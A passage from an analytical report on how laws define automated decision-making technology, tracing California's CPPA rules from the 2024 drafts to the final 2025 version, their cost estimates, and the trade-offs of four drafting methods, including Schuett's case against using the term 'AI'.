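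The draft excluded spreadsheets and calculators only if they did none of these things, and it barred businesses from using them to get around the rules. Its example of a covered use was a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft gave the example of a business that runs an analysis in a spreadsheet to decide whom to promote. An employer might do this by fitting a regression to the records of its successful managers and using the weights to score junior staff. That would be Table B in a spreadsheet. Table A would also have been covered, because the definition did not depend on who or what set the weights.

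Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* reports that the board's draft of November 2024 kept the same approach. Businesses objected that the draft regulated human decisions merely because technology had informed them. One comment published by the CPPA cited a medical test used to help decide who can join a clinical trial and a review website that helps a business choose a plumber. The second example has some basis in the March draft, which had treated access to contract work as a significant decision.

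In April 2025 the board told its staff to narrow the rules. The chair, Jennifer Urban, called the result "cut to the bone", according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The board adopted that version in July. The rules received final approval on 23 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | March 2024 draft | Final rules |
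|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | executes, replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| A reviewer treats a score as the main factor | covered | outside, if the reviewer's involvement is sufficient |
| Spreadsheets | outside, unless they execute, replace or substantially facilitate decisions | outside, unless they replace human decisions |

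Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the test for human involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The final text still excludes calculators and spreadsheets, provided they do not replace human decision-making, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments* explains. Like Colorado's 2024 list, this one excludes almost nothing that the definition would otherwise cover. An employer whose spreadsheet alone determines whom it promotes is therefore covered, even though the final text no longer includes the promotion example.

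A business can take its scoring rule outside the definition by adding a qualified reviewer, as the National Law Review points out. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and an officer spends five minutes on each. The review would take about 830 hours a year, less than half of a full-time job. The regulator could argue that five minutes is too short to analyse a file properly, but it would need evidence of how the officer works. By accepting a larger gap in coverage, California reduced the number of scoring rules that its definition covers unnecessarily.

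### Predicted costs

The CPPA (2024) estimated in August 2024 that its package of rules, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would affect 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year. The ADMT rules made up $835 million of that and would cost another $125 million to $250 million in each later year. According to Privacy World, the revised draft cut the estimated first-year cost of the package by about $2.25 billion, or 64%, and the cost of the ADMT rules by 83%. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the package's estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

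These figures do not show how much the wide definition alone would have cost. If the 83% applies to the first-year figure, the ADMT rules became about $690 million cheaper, which is less than a third of the package's total first-year saving. Not all of the $690 million is due to the definition, because the agency also cut the number of uses that the ADMT rules covered. The November 2024 draft applied to behavioural advertising, for example, but the final ADMT duties apply only to significant decisions.

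The agency's final figures also have problems. The CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, compares the adopted rules with a stricter and a less strict alternative. It puts the cost of the less strict one at $7.8 billion, $3 billion more than the adopted rules, probably because the agency calculated the alternatives against its earlier draft and did not update them. The statement also predicts benefits of $282 billion over ten years, but IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* notes that these come largely from the audits and risk assessments reducing crime. The predicted benefits therefore don't support a wide definition of ADMT.

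Business groups considered the official cost estimates far too low. CMC (2024), an analysis commissioned by business, argued that including companies outside California could add several billion dollars to the first-year cost. It also predicted that automated decision-making could raise the state's output by 7%, or $400 billion a year by 2036, so discouraging even a small part of its use would cost tens of billions a year, according to CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024). The argument about lost output is weak for points tables. Lenders have used them for decades, so the economy already has most of the gains, and a duty to explain a score would not usually make a lender stop using it.

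These dollar figures are all forecasts, and nobody seems to have published what businesses have actually spent under the final rules. The evidence from New York is firmer but more limited. The task force lost months to its definition, and agencies reported 86 tools under a narrower one, but neither fact shows how much it costs to regulate a harmless spreadsheet.

### Four drafting methods

Drafters have tried to exclude harmless tools in four main ways, and each makes different mistakes.

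| Method | Example | Harmless tool it may cover | Harmful tool it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | the EU's abandoned list of 2021 | a regression that forecasts a canteen's orders | a table whose points officials set by hand |
| List of excluded tools | Local Law 35's exclusion of spreadsheets | any trivial tool that nobody thought to list | a scorecard in a spreadsheet |
| Condition on human reliance | California's final rules | a program that assigns parking spaces by itself | a score that reviewers almost always follow |
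| Use and effect | Richardson's narrow definition | a sum that helps a clerk check eligibility | a tool whose effect on people nobody has noticed |

Richardson objects that lists of techniques use terms, such as "linear regression", that mean little to many of the officials and judges who have to apply them. For scoring rules, the main fault of such lists is that they classify a table by how it was made, and a regulator can learn little from that about whether the table harms anyone.

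Excluding named tools is easy for businesses to understand, but the same regression can run in a spreadsheet, on a website or in a bank's main computer system. Drafters who notice this add a condition about how people use the tool, as California did, and that condition alone then determines whether the tool is excluded. Colorado's 2026 exclusion for spreadsheets instead depends, once again, on how a table was made.

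Tests based on how much a decision relies on software work well for software that merely informs the decision, but they have the weaknesses already seen in New York's hiring law. A law with such a test also covers trivial automation unless it is separately limited to important decisions.

Definitions by use and effect come closest to the purpose of the laws. They cover all three example tables if the tables are used to decide who gets a loan, but not if they are only used to rank suppliers of printer paper. Their weakness is that they cover too much, because almost everything a benefits office does affects somebody's access to benefits. This does little harm when the duty is to add a spreadsheet to an inventory, which may take an hour. But an annual independent audit of the same spreadsheet would be wasteful, so a law that requires audits needs a narrower definition or an exemption for simple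 arithmetic.

### Whether a law needs the word "AI"

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett 2019) argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope, because existing definitions fail the most important requirements for a legal definition. It recommends that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce and name the main causes. These may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the world. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems* similarly advises US states to define the particular systems that concern them.

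A law covering scoring rules is best defined by their application. A law on credit scoring would apply to Tables A, B and C without anyone having to decide whether a logistic regression "infers". Regulation B already works this way in US lending. Defining the law by technique would be less helpful, because a law on "statistical models" would restart the argument about tables that people set by hand after studying data.

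California followed part of this advice when it removed the term "artificial intelligence" from its rules. One commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The CPPA replied that its definition covers any technology that meets the test, including AI. The reply is convincing because the definition depends on computation and its role in a decision. California's rules do have a gap, but it comes from the condition on human involvement.

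The best reply to Schuett is that lawmakers can name only the risks they already know about. If a law covered only scores for credit, jobs and housing, an electricity company could score new customers to decide who must pay a deposit, and the law would not apply until the legislature added that use. A general definition would cover the score from the start. New York's task force could not have listed the risky applications in advance because its members did not know what the city was using, and Richardson's wide definition is meant for that situation.

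This reply justifies a general term, but "AI" is a poor choice. EPIC's *What's in a Name* points out that a less complex system is not necessarily less harmful or more accurate, and an inventory limited to AI could have missed the Dutch student score. A better reason to mention AI is that some duties make sense only for systems that learned from data. Table A, for example, has no training data to check. A law can put this limit in the duty itself. It can require anyone who fitted a score to past records to examine those records for bias, and apply its other duties to every score used for the same decision.
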